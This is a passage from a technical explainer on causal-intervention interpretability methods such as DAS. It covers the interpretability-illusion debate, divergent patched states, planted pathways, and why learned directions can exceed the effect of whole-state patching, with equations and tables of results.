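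The two prompts in each test pair differ only in the order of the names, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The correct answer to both is "Mary". But a patch that copies only the position signal should make the model take the name from the wrong position and output "John". The source run's output would therefore be the wrong target, as with other intermediate variables, so Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the difference between the two names' logits.

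They learned one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The score is the percentage by which the patch reduces the model's preference for "Mary". At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and at 200% the preference has completely reversed. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

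| What the patch copies | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its part that later layers read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
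| Only the rest of it | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in "Mary", but patching one learned direction inside it removes almost half of the preference for that name. Most of this effect depends on the part of the direction that is disconnected from the rest of the model. This part is easy to identify in an MLP because the hidden activations affect later computation only through a matrix that maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. The learned direction has a length of about 0.65 inside the disconnected subspace and 0.75 outside it, which is close to an equal mixture, where both lengths would be 0.71.

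The layer might instead represent name position in more than one dimension. Makelov and colleagues tested this by learning a 100-dimensional subspace, which reduced the logit difference by 62%. When they patched the disconnected and readable parts as separate directions, so that a difference in one could no longer change the other, the reduction fell to 17%.

They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This change reduced the logit difference more than the original direction did. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect seems to depend on the layer's position in the network rather than what it computes.

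### Accepting the residual stream direction

Patching the direction in the residual stream also scores higher than patching the whole state, at 140.7% versus 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues still accept this direction as a faithful representation of name position because it passed several further checks. The next section explains how patching a direction can score higher than patching the whole state.

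No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all the later layers, so the test uses the 192-dimensional subspace from which three name mover heads compute where to attend. The learned direction has 91% of its length in this subspace, compared with about 50% for a random direction. Patching only the component in this subspace still gives 127.5%.

They also calculated the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. This calculation does not use DAS training, but the resulting direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along the calculated direction reduces the logit difference by 111.5%. The heads known to detect name position were the only components whose output along the learned direction differed between the two name orders.

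Together, these checks show that the right components write to the direction and the right ones read from it. This is much stronger evidence than a patching score, but it requires knowing which components are involved. For most concepts that researchers study with DAS or CDE, nobody has identified them.

The architecture is another reason to trust the residual stream more than an MLP's hidden activations. The stream is a bottleneck, so whatever earlier layers have written at the last token must pass through its state there. An MLP's hidden activations are on a side branch, so a signal can pass from layer 7 to layer 9 without going through them.

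Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The residual stream feeds the feature into the MLP, so the hidden activations vary with it, including in their disconnected subspace. The MLP's output matrix can write in any direction of the stream, so some hidden direction would imitate the feature if a patch activated it. A disconnected direction that varies with the feature can combine with this dormant one to form a misleading direction, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. CDE and CausalGym patch the residual stream, which avoids the problem in MLP layers but does not rule out dormant directions in the stream itself.

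### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

The same mechanism helps to explain why ROME, a method for changing a fact that a language model has learned, can work even at layers that don't seem to store the fact, as other researchers had found. ROME adds a rank-one matrix $ab^\top$ to the output matrix $W$ of one MLP layer. For a hidden activation $x$, this adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to the layer's output.

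A patch along $d$ adds $(d^\top\Delta)\,Wd$ to the output of the same layer. An edit with

$$a = (d^\top\Delta)\,Wd \quad\text{and}\quad b^\top x_b = 1$$

where $x_b$ is the activation in the base run, therefore has exactly the same effect at that token. Every patch along one direction in an MLP corresponds to a rank-one edit in this way.

Makelov and colleagues trained such patches in GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches often worked, but their effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation. Conversely, they approximated ROME's edits at layers 20 to 35 with a closely related intervention along one direction. This intervention also stopped working without the disconnected part.

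An edit that uses a dormant pathway can be good, because its purpose is to change the model, but it isn't evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that good directions usually have a disconnected part too, because the directions along which states vary on real inputs need not be perpendicular to everything that later layers ignore. In the three-unit network, for example, the states vary along $(1, 0, 1)$, but the output depends only on their component along $(0, 2, 1)$.

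They illustrate this with the third unit, the supposedly correct direction. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. The output is 1.8 instead of 5 when the patching formula uses this shorter vector. The third unit keeps only 20% of its effect, so it fails the same test as the MLP direction.

The 20% depends on not rescaling the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that the readable part spans, which is the same as rescaling that part to length one, and the output is then 5. The readable part of the "illusory" direction also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction and both candidates have the same readable part. The calculation in the reply is therefore not a fair version of the test, but the fair version can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

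Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the correct one. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream. That would be a less natural description, because different components usually do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changes only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets about 92% of the original sentences right, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without visibly changing behaviour, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in this task is about 3.5, which makes "Mary" 33 times as probable as "John". Reducing the difference by 46.7% lowers this ratio to about 6.5, which is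 a substantial effect for one component in a circuit where several contribute.

Their objection to the experiment on facts seems stronger. Each direction was trained to swap the answers of a single pair of facts and then evaluated on that same pair. Such a direction only needs to produce one known answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and found an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Both groups locate this information in the residual stream, and they disagree mainly about how to interpret a patch that works outside it.

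Wu and colleagues say that a well-supported case of such a patch would be "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". For example, the MLP might contain two representations of name position whose effects normally cancel. In the algebra above, the directions $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(d_1 - d_2)/\sqrt2$ move the state along $d_2$ by equal and opposite amounts. Patching the whole activation has no effect because it includes both directions, while patching only one of them has an effect.

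Some attention heads do partly cancel each other's effects, so the same could be happening here. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because a random MLP gives the same result and every MLP layer along the route would need its own cancelling pair. Ordinary inputs on which the two effects stop cancelling would be good evidence for real structure, since the supposedly dormant direction would then be active in normal use.

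A patch that acts through a dormant pathway is consistent with the claim that changing a direction is enough to control the output, but it undermines the claim that the model normally uses that direction to determine its answer.

### States that no input produces

A dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) calls a patched state divergent if it lies outside the range of states that real inputs produce.

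Patching one direction can easily move a state outside the region that its class normally occupies. Suppose that the states of one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some patches must leave the region unless it is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measure divergence for mean differences, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS.

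Divergence is often harmless. The patch may move the state only along directions that do not affect later layers. Or the later layers may use only the sign of a value, so changing it from 2 to 5 creates an unusual state but does not change the output.

It is harmful to claims about the model's normal mechanism if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for real inputs of that kind. One of their examples has four inputs and three hidden units, and a positive total from the hidden units means class A. The third unit computes

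$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is zero for every natural state of either class. The mean difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the class B state $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, for which the third unit is 0.5 and the others are zero. The network now answers "A", but only because of a unit that it never uses to recognise class A.

This shows that a single linear direction can activate a hidden pathway, even without gradient descent. But the example adds the entire mean difference, as in steering. Patching only the component along that direction from either class A state gives approximately $(0.33, 0.33, 1, -0.33)$. All three units are then zero and the answer doesn't change, so an ordinary patch would not mislead anyone here.

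Grant and colleagues show that a patch can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so they recommend testing in many contexts. To reduce divergence from natural states, they add a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. With a small penalty, Boundless DAS on Alpaca produced more natural states without losing accuracy. They stress that a patch may still act through hidden pathways even when divergence is smaller.

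### Planted pathways in the residual stream

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether DAS would use such pathways. They added artificial pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure none was active on any test prompt. They then trained one direction in the residual stream, and switched the added pathways off to measure how much of each patch's success depended on them.

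When the task was to choose between "he" and "she" after sentences such as "The king from Paris said that", 81–100% of the successful DAS patches got more than half of their effect from the planted pathways for three of the four kinds of pathway. On subject-verb agreement, at most 7% of the successful patches did so in GPT-2 small, but 47–76% did in Qwen2.5-7B. So gradient descent readily uses a hidden pathway when an effective one exists, and training in the residual stream doesn't prevent this.

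Liu and Chen designed the pathways in this experiment to strongly influence the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often effective pathways exist naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This limit also held for ordinary DAS on gender and number.

Liu and Chen found one possible exception in Qwen2.5-7B. When they prevented DAS from using its usual direction and the few strongest directions of variation, about 30% of its successes on number agreement relied on such neurons. But DAS rarely succeeded under this restriction, and nobody can confirm that these cases used the wrong mechanism, because there was no planted pathway to switch off.

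The low figures for ordinary patches are evidence only against pathways that push individual neurons out of their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80–94% of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism by pushing neurons out of range. It detected at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron within its normal range and produced only an unusual combination of activations.

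Measuring how far the patched state is from natural states doesn't solve the problem either, because on the gender task, patches that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Penalising unusual activity in the later layers was more effective in GPT-2. It reduced the share of successes that came mainly from visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

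### Non-linear maps can align anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible function may take the place of the rotation in DAS. They prove that researchers can then align any algorithm with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
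- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

This works because every input is assumed to have its own state. A sufficiently complex function can therefore identify the input from its state and compute the value the algorithm would have at this point. It can then set the patched state to whichever one makes the later layers give the required answer. Since the function carries out the algorithm itself, we learn nothing about the network from a perfect score.

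Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions. On the task about John and Mary, the functions reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The tests used held-out sentences, so an ordinary split into training and test data didn't expose the problem. The proof shows only that a suitable function exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs.

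The theorem doesn't apply to a single linear direction, because a patch along one direction can only move each state along the same line. But it does show how much the evidence from DAS depends on this restriction. A direction that works is informative partly because most networks and concepts would have no such direction. Linear maps with hundreds of dimensions fall between a single direction and the maps the theorem covers. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' remark that even these sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy and may "learn the task". As with the control tasks described earlier, the concern is that the method can add something the network didn't already do.

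### Several explanations can fit perfectly

Even a correct test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check almost every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

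They tried two different algorithms for this function and found 159 ways of assigning the algorithms' variables to hidden units that achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect assignments, so the test could not determine which algorithm the network used or where. They also found 85 parts of the network that each computed the function perfectly on their own. In a larger set of networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment. The typical number of perfect assignments grew with the size of the network but fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which suggests that models that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative assignments.

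These experiments assign variables to groups of neurons in tiny networks, without learning any directions, so they don't show how many directions would work for gender in GPT-J. But the three-unit network from earlier shows that the problem can also affect single directions. A patch along $d = (d_1, d_2, d_3)$, where these are now the three coordinates, has exactly the right effect whenever

$$(d_1 + d_3)(2d_2 + d_3) = 1$$

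The third unit satisfies this equation, as do $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$ (the direction in which the states vary), and $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt5$ (the direction that the output reads). Infinitely many other directions also satisfy it. All of them give the right answer for every pair of inputs, so a larger dataset wouldn't help to choose between them.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Any of these directions can set the network's output to 5. A researcher who wants to know where the network stores its input needs other evidence, such as which units real inputs activate and which units the output reads.

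## Why a learned direction can change the output more than the whole state

In CausalGym, patching the whole state usually changes the output less than patching along one learned direction, even though the whole-state patch copies everything the other patch does and more. Arora and colleagues included whole-state patching as a baseline and called it "a significantly more expressive intervention than any methods we tested". In the smallest Pythia model, whole-state patching has an average log odds ratio of 1.40, while DAS reaches 3.94 with a single direction. On one garden path task, the two scores are 1.18 and 7.55.

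Dormant pathways and unnatural states may explain particular cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general explanation based on the geometry of the patch. It predicts how large a direction's effect can be and explains why some losses lead to the largest effects.

### How the effects of the parts add up

Let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds $z$ with respect to the state at the site, taken halfway between the base and source states. If the output responds roughly linearly, moving the state by $v$ changes $z$ by $w^\top v$. Whole-state patching moves the state by $\Delta$, and a patch along $d$ moves it by $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$. Their effects, $G$ and $e(d)$, are therefore

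$$G \approx w^\top\Delta, \qquad e(d) \approx (w^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$$

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, but the output depends equally on both coordinates. The table compares a whole-state patch with patches along two perpendicular directions.

| What the patch copies | Change in the state | Effect on $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
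| the component along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| the component along (0.383, −0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The patch along (0.924, 0.383) raises the second coordinate by 0.354, although the inputs don't differ in that coordinate. The patch along the perpendicular direction lowers it by the same amount. A whole-state patch makes both changes, so they cancel. Patching only along (0.924, 0.383) leaves out the decrease that would have offset the increase, so it changes the output more.

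The inputs differ along (1, 0), and patching along that direction has an effect of exactly 1, the same as patching the whole state. Patching along (0.924, 0.383) has a larger effect, but this does not make that direction a better description of the concept.

The same addition works in any number of dimensions. If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of whole-state patching. So patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining directions have a negative total effect.

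### The range of possible effects

Training uses one direction for many pairs, so we need the average effect. Define the matrix

$$M = \tfrac12\,\overline{\left(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\right)}$$

where the bar is an average over pairs. The average effect of a patch along $d$ is then

$$\overline{e(d)} \approx d^\top M d$$

For the example above,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

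Each diagonal entry of $M$ is the effect of patching one coordinate, so the sum of these entries, the trace, is the effect of patching the whole state. Here the trace is $1 + 0 = 1$.

The largest and smallest possible effects come from the eigenvalues of $M$. Let $\lambda_1$ be the largest eigenvalue and $\lambda_D$ the smallest, where $D$ is the dimension of the state. Because $M$ is symmetric, its eigenvectors are perpendicular, so we can write $d$ as a mix of them with coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_D$. This gives

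$$d^\top M d = \sum_j c_j^2\,\lambda_j$$

The squared coefficients add up to 1 because $d$ has length 1. The effect is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues and can take any value from $\lambda_D$ to $\lambda_1$. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, so no direction has a larger effect than the one in the table.

The model and the pairs determine this range, and the loss determines where in the range training ends up. A logit-difference loss keeps falling as the average effect grows, so training ends up at $\lambda_1$. If a loss depends only on the average effect and is lowest at a target value within the range, training leads to a direction with that effect. Cross-entropy behaves almost like the logit difference until it saturates.

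For a single pair, there is also a simple picture of where the maximum comes from. The part that a patch copies is perpendicular to the part it leaves out. By Thales' theorem, every state that a patch along some direction can produce therefore lies on a sphere, with the base and source states at opposite ends of a diameter. Moving from the base state to the centre changes $z$ by $\tfrac12 w^\top\Delta$. Moving from the centre to the surface in the direction of $w$ adds $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert$. The largest effect is therefore

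$$\lambda_1 = \tfrac12\left(w^\top\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right)$$

This is larger than $w^\top\Delta$ unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. It also explains the small excess in the earlier training example, which had base state (1, 2), source state (3, 1), and an output that responded to the first coordinate. The sphere has centre (2, 1.5) and radius 1.12, so a patch can raise the first coordinate to 3.12, compared with 3 in the source state.

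If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ and $\Delta$ is still $(1, 0)$, whole-state patching has no effect, but the best direction has an effect of ½. That direction is the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes. The illusion in that paper therefore has the same geometry as the ordinary excess.

### Predicting the maximum from one angle

Let $\theta$ be the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, and let $\varphi$ be the angle from $\Delta$ to a direction $d$ that lies between them. Dividing the effect of $d$ by the effect of the whole state gives

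$$\frac{e(d)}{G} = \frac{\cos\varphi\,\cos(\theta-\varphi)}{\cos\theta}$$

This ratio is 1 at $\varphi = 0$ and at $\varphi = \theta$, so patching along $\Delta$ or along $w$ has the same effect as patching the whole state. Every direction between them has a larger effect. The maximum is halfway, at $\varphi = \theta/2$, where the ratio is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{G} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

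| Angle $\theta$ | Largest effect, as a multiple of the whole-state effect |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 |
| 45° | 1.2 |
| 60° | 1.5 |
| 73.1° | 2.2 |
| 79.7° | 3.3 |
| 83.2° | 4.7 |

The formula holds across many pairs if they all share the same direction $w$. They nearly do at the last state before the output when a task has only two possible answers. Only a rescaling and the unembedding remain, so the gradients of different pairs point in almost the same direction. The relevant angle is then between this shared gradient and the difference between the two classes' mean states.

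Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7°, with half of the cases between 73.1° and 83.2°. The best direction should therefore typically have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. Its effect can be this much larger because, at an angle so close to 90°, most of the difference between the classes' states doesn't affect the choice between the two answers.

The formula also helps explain why the mean difference came so close to whole-state patching in the corrected CausalGym results. If all pairs change the state along one line, the mean difference lies on that line, and patching along it has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

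### Measured effects at the last state

At the last state before the output, patching the whole state always has an effect of exactly $T$, so the size of any excess over $T$ is clear. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at this state in fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. They kept the 1,168 combinations of model and task that had enough independent test pairs and a total effect clearly above zero. Within each combination, they used the same data and the same three random starting directions for every loss.

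| Loss | Effect after one pass through the data | Effect after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | medians of 1.64–3.00 $T$ across models, 76–97% of the maximum | 81–98% of the maximum |
| Squared error aimed at $T$ | median distance of 3.0% from $T$ | median distance of 2.4% from $T$ |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | medians of 0.91–1.06 $T$ across models | medians of 0.95–1.08 $T$ across models |

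Changing only the loss reduces the effect from two or three times $T$ to about $T$. The model, the pairs and the form of the patch are the same in every row, so this is strong evidence that the excess comes from the loss. More training doesn't remove the excess, and with cross-entropy it moves the effect slightly closer to the maximum.

Individual results for Jensen-Shannon divergence vary widely around the medians, from −0.15 to 1.95 $T$, probably because this loss compares whole distributions, and pairs can differ in many tokens besides the two answers. The study didn't include CDE's symmetrised KL divergence, but that loss has the same target as Jensen-Shannon divergence, so its median would probably be near $T$, with similar variation.

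One typical case is Llama-3.2-3B on a task about which language people speak in a city. On all 100 test pairs, a direction trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than replacing the entire input. Its average effect was close to 2.68 $T$, the median for tasks with two answers, and the largest effect the researchers could find for any direction was 3.01 $T$.

The theory's predictions were accurate at this site. Before any direction was trained, the angle predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. The learned directions were close to the predicted best direction, with median cosine similarities of 0.89–0.98.

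These checks leave out Gemma-2-9B, which limits its final logits with the function $30\tanh(o/30)$, making the response less linear. In 47 of its 71 tasks, at least one direction had an effect significantly above the predicted maximum. With the limit removed, this happened in none of them.

A learned direction's effect usually still exceeds $T$ on new prompts of the same kind. On held-out RAVEL prompts, it did so in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed $T$.

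### When cross-entropy stays below the total effect

Some direction had an effect above $T$ in 1,124 of the 1,168 cases, and training with cross-entropy found one in 1,096 of those. In one of the other 28, a sentiment task in Pythia-160m, training was too short. After one pass, one of the three random starts reached only 0.15 $T$, while the others reached about 1.4 $T$. After ten passes, the average was 2.10 $T$.

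The other 27 exceptions all use the "ever" constructions from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, where making an already improbable word even less probable barely reduces cross-entropy. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction with the largest effect changes the log odds by a median of 44, of which 41 come from lowering the logit of "ever". Directions trained with cross-entropy change the log odds by only 7.6–8.1 in each of the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is more than the total effect in three of them (5.1–5.8) but less than in Gemma-2-9B (8.7).

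Sometimes no single direction can reach $T$. Suppose $w$ and $\Delta$ are both $(1, 0)$ in one pair and both $(0, 1)$ in another. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each pair. A patch along a unit vector $d = (d_1, d_2)$ has effects of $d_1^2$ and $d_2^2$, which sum to 1, so their average is always ½. The John and Mary task is similar when it uses twenty different names, because each pair of names has its own direction in the unembedding. In that case, one direction trained with cross-entropy reached only 0.15–0.23 $T$, but sixteen reached 1.13–1.60 $T$.

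For tasks with two answers, patching more directions makes little difference to the size of the effect. In theory, the maximum effect is the same for any number of dimensions smaller than the full state's. In the models without a logit limit, patching 64 dimensions produced 97–100% of the effect of patching one. The effect would fall to that of patching the whole state only if the patch also included the remaining directions that counteract it.

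The excess also grows with model size. In the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of cross-entropy DAS, in multiples of $T$, grew by a median of 16–29% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes, and the largest possible effect grew by 24–41%. Models in a family also differ in other ways, so size may not be the only cause. Still, a DAS score that rises with model size is weak evidence that larger models represent a concept more clearly.

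### Effects at sites inside the network

Patching the whole state at a single position in a middle layer often has a much smaller effect than $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured this effect at each site and compared it with the effect of patching along a direction trained there using cross-entropy. The sites were the last token of each sentence region in every second layer, and the comparison covered 78 tasks in six models with up to about a billion parameters.

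The difference between the base and source inputs reached 18,221 of these sites. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them (90%), by a median of 0.14 $T$. This was most common in grammatical tasks, at 94–97% of sites, compared with 53–81% for sentiment, names and facts about entities.

One example uses the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and a negative version with different words. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at "cherished" has an effect of 0.09 $T$, while copying only the component along a learned direction has an effect of 0.86 $T$. Someone who saw only the DAS result would conclude that this site carries most of the sentiment the model uses.

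Whole-state patching can underestimate a site's importance if the model needs information from two words together. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by also patching each site together with one other region in the same layer and subtracting the effect of patching that region alone. They called the larger of the two measurements for each site $G^*$. DAS still had a significantly larger effect than $G^*$ at 15,998 sites. In total, 51–64% of DAS's effect was in excess of $G^*$, depending on the model and how the effects were added up.

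At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in this more generous test. Most of these effects were small (median 0.04 $T$), though one in ten was above about 0.43 $T$. They match the pattern of a hidden pathway, as Grant and colleagues use the term, but in unmodified models and ordinary tasks.

A defender of DAS could again reply that such a site carries both the concept and another feature that cancels its effect. Whole-state patching can't rule this out because it measures only the net effect, but it does show that the model passes on almost nothing from the site.

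### How patches redirect attention

Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. An attention head at the last word scores every earlier position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. A patch at an earlier word can therefore act by changing the information there or by increasing that word's weight.

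Let $a$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the state at the patched word. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by $a^\top\Delta$, and a patch along $d$ changes it by $(a^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$. This is the same formula as before with $a$ in place of $w$, so the largest possible change is

$$\tfrac12\left(a^\top\Delta + \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right)$$

Suppose that a head gives a word only 1% of its attention and that $a$ is perpendicular to $\Delta$. Patching the whole state then leaves the word's score unchanged and its weight at 1%. If $\lVert a\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert = 12$, patching along the best direction raises the score by 6, which multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by about 400 and brings the weight to 80%, so the head now copies mostly from that word.

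Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much this matters by repeating the patches with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the base run. At "cherished" in layer 10, the effect of the learned direction fell from 0.86 $T$ to 0.09 $T$. Over all sites in the six models, freezing attention removed 58% of the amount by which DAS's effect exceeded that of whole-state patching, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. At the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching showed no positive effect, freezing attention removed 75% of DAS's effect.

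Freezing attention removed a median of 57–72% of DAS's effect on words like "any" and on questions with a missing object, but only 16–26% on number and gender agreement. At the last word, freezing removes nothing after the final layer because no attention steps remain. The direction's effect exceeds the whole state's there directly because of the angle between the gradient and the difference in states.

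The score formula is accurate for the next attention layer, but attention often rises most in a later layer. The formula is also no better than simple measures, such as the size of $\Delta$, at predicting which sites depend on attention. The freezing experiment is the stronger evidence because it measures the contribution of all later attention without relying on the formula.

### Training for the site's own effect

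If the excess comes from the loss, changing the target should remove it inside the network too. A squared error aimed at $T$ isn't enough, because most sites don't pass on the full effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this loss produced effects a median of 0.09 $T$ above whole-state patching, nearly as much as the 0.11 $T$ from cross-entropy. These medians include sites without a significant excess. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also produced effects at most of the sites where whole-state patching had no effect.

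They then used $G$, the measured effect of patching the whole state at each site, as the target for the same squared error. A straight line fitted to the results showed an effect of about 0.91 times $G$, with no constant excess. The mean difference, which needs no training, gave a similar line with a slope of 0.88.

Patching along an untrained direction can also change the output more than patching the whole state. Patching along the mean difference produced 0.88 times the total whole-state effect across sites, and patching along the average gradient produced 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them produced 2.11 times the whole-state effect. Losses that reward larger effects lead training towards directions of this kind.

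CDE has an advantage here because it patches every position in a layer. When inputs line up token for token, its loss target is therefore exactly what whole-state patching produces at the same site. This should limit how far the direction's effect exceeds that of the whole state, but Roger's scores can't be used to confirm this because they don't go above 1.

A direction can also match the whole-state effect without being the concept's direction. In the example with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ has an effect of 1, the same as patching along $(1, 0)$. But it moves the state by $(0.5, 0.5)$, so half of the effect comes from a coordinate in which the inputs don't differ. With thousands of dimensions, many directions have the target effect, and a loss that uses only the average effect is the same for all of them.

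### CausalGym's ranking relative to the whole state

CausalGym's tables include whole-state patching, so we can compare the other methods' published scores with it. The table gives the median ratio over the 29 tasks.

| Pythia size | DAS | Probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.06 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 70 million | 3.08 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 410 million | 2.09 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.08 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
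| 6.9 billion | 2.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The swapped positions in the released code lower the ratios for the probe and the mean difference, but correcting them doesn't remove DAS's lead. Across all nine sizes, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. The six other methods scored higher than whole-state patching in 112 of 1,740 comparisons, usually by a few per cent. This fits the theory, since only DAS trains on a loss that rewards a larger effect.

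DAS scored higher than whole-state patching because it had larger effects in equally important regions of the sentence. The benchmark uses each method's best region in every layer, so DAS could also have scored higher by finding more important regions. To check this, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured whole-state patching in six models at the regions where DAS did best. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there, measured as $G^*$, as at its own best regions.

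Their map of one task shows how this can mislead a reader about where the model holds information. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the strongest whole-state effect in Pythia-1b moves away from "No" after layer 3, but DAS still has its largest effect there up to layer 8. From layer 6 onwards, a learned direction at "No" has an effect of 1.1–1.4 $T$, while whole-state patching reaches at most 0.06 $T$. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect. So the model seems to have moved almost all of the information it needs to later words, but training produces a direction that makes it attend back to "No".

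Measuring selectivity doesn't reveal this kind of problem, because a control task with arbitrary answers tests what a method can force on the task as a whole. Comparing DAS with whole-state patching at each site shows where DAS's extra effect arises.

### Why accuracy can hide the excess

Many studies report interchange intervention accuracy instead of a change in log odds. Suppose the log odds are 3 after whole-state patching and 10 after a learned patch. Both count as correct, so the accuracy is the same even though the learned patch raises the log odds far above their value in the source run.

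The excess can still appear in accuracy when whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state gives the model's own accuracy on the source inputs, which had medians of 93–97% across models. Directions trained with cross-entropy reached 96–100%, and those trained with a squared error reached 86–94%. A patch can therefore make the model more accurate than it is on the source inputs, which supports Sutter and colleagues' concern that an alignment method may itself learn part of the task.

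Cross-entropy gave an effect above $T$ in 1,103 cases, but its accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in only 555 of them. In another 317, both methods got every test pair right, so cross-entropy could not score higher. The difference in accuracy was larger inside the network. At sites with an excess, DAS had a median accuracy of 33%, compared with 16% for whole-state patching.

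### A reporting check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect $e$ together with the effect of whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure $G^*$, the whole-state effect alone or together with one other region, and give its confidence interval.
2. Report the ratio $e/G^*$. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the loss selected, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
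3. If $G^*$ is not clearly above zero but $e$ is, don't treat $e$ as evidence that the model uses the site.

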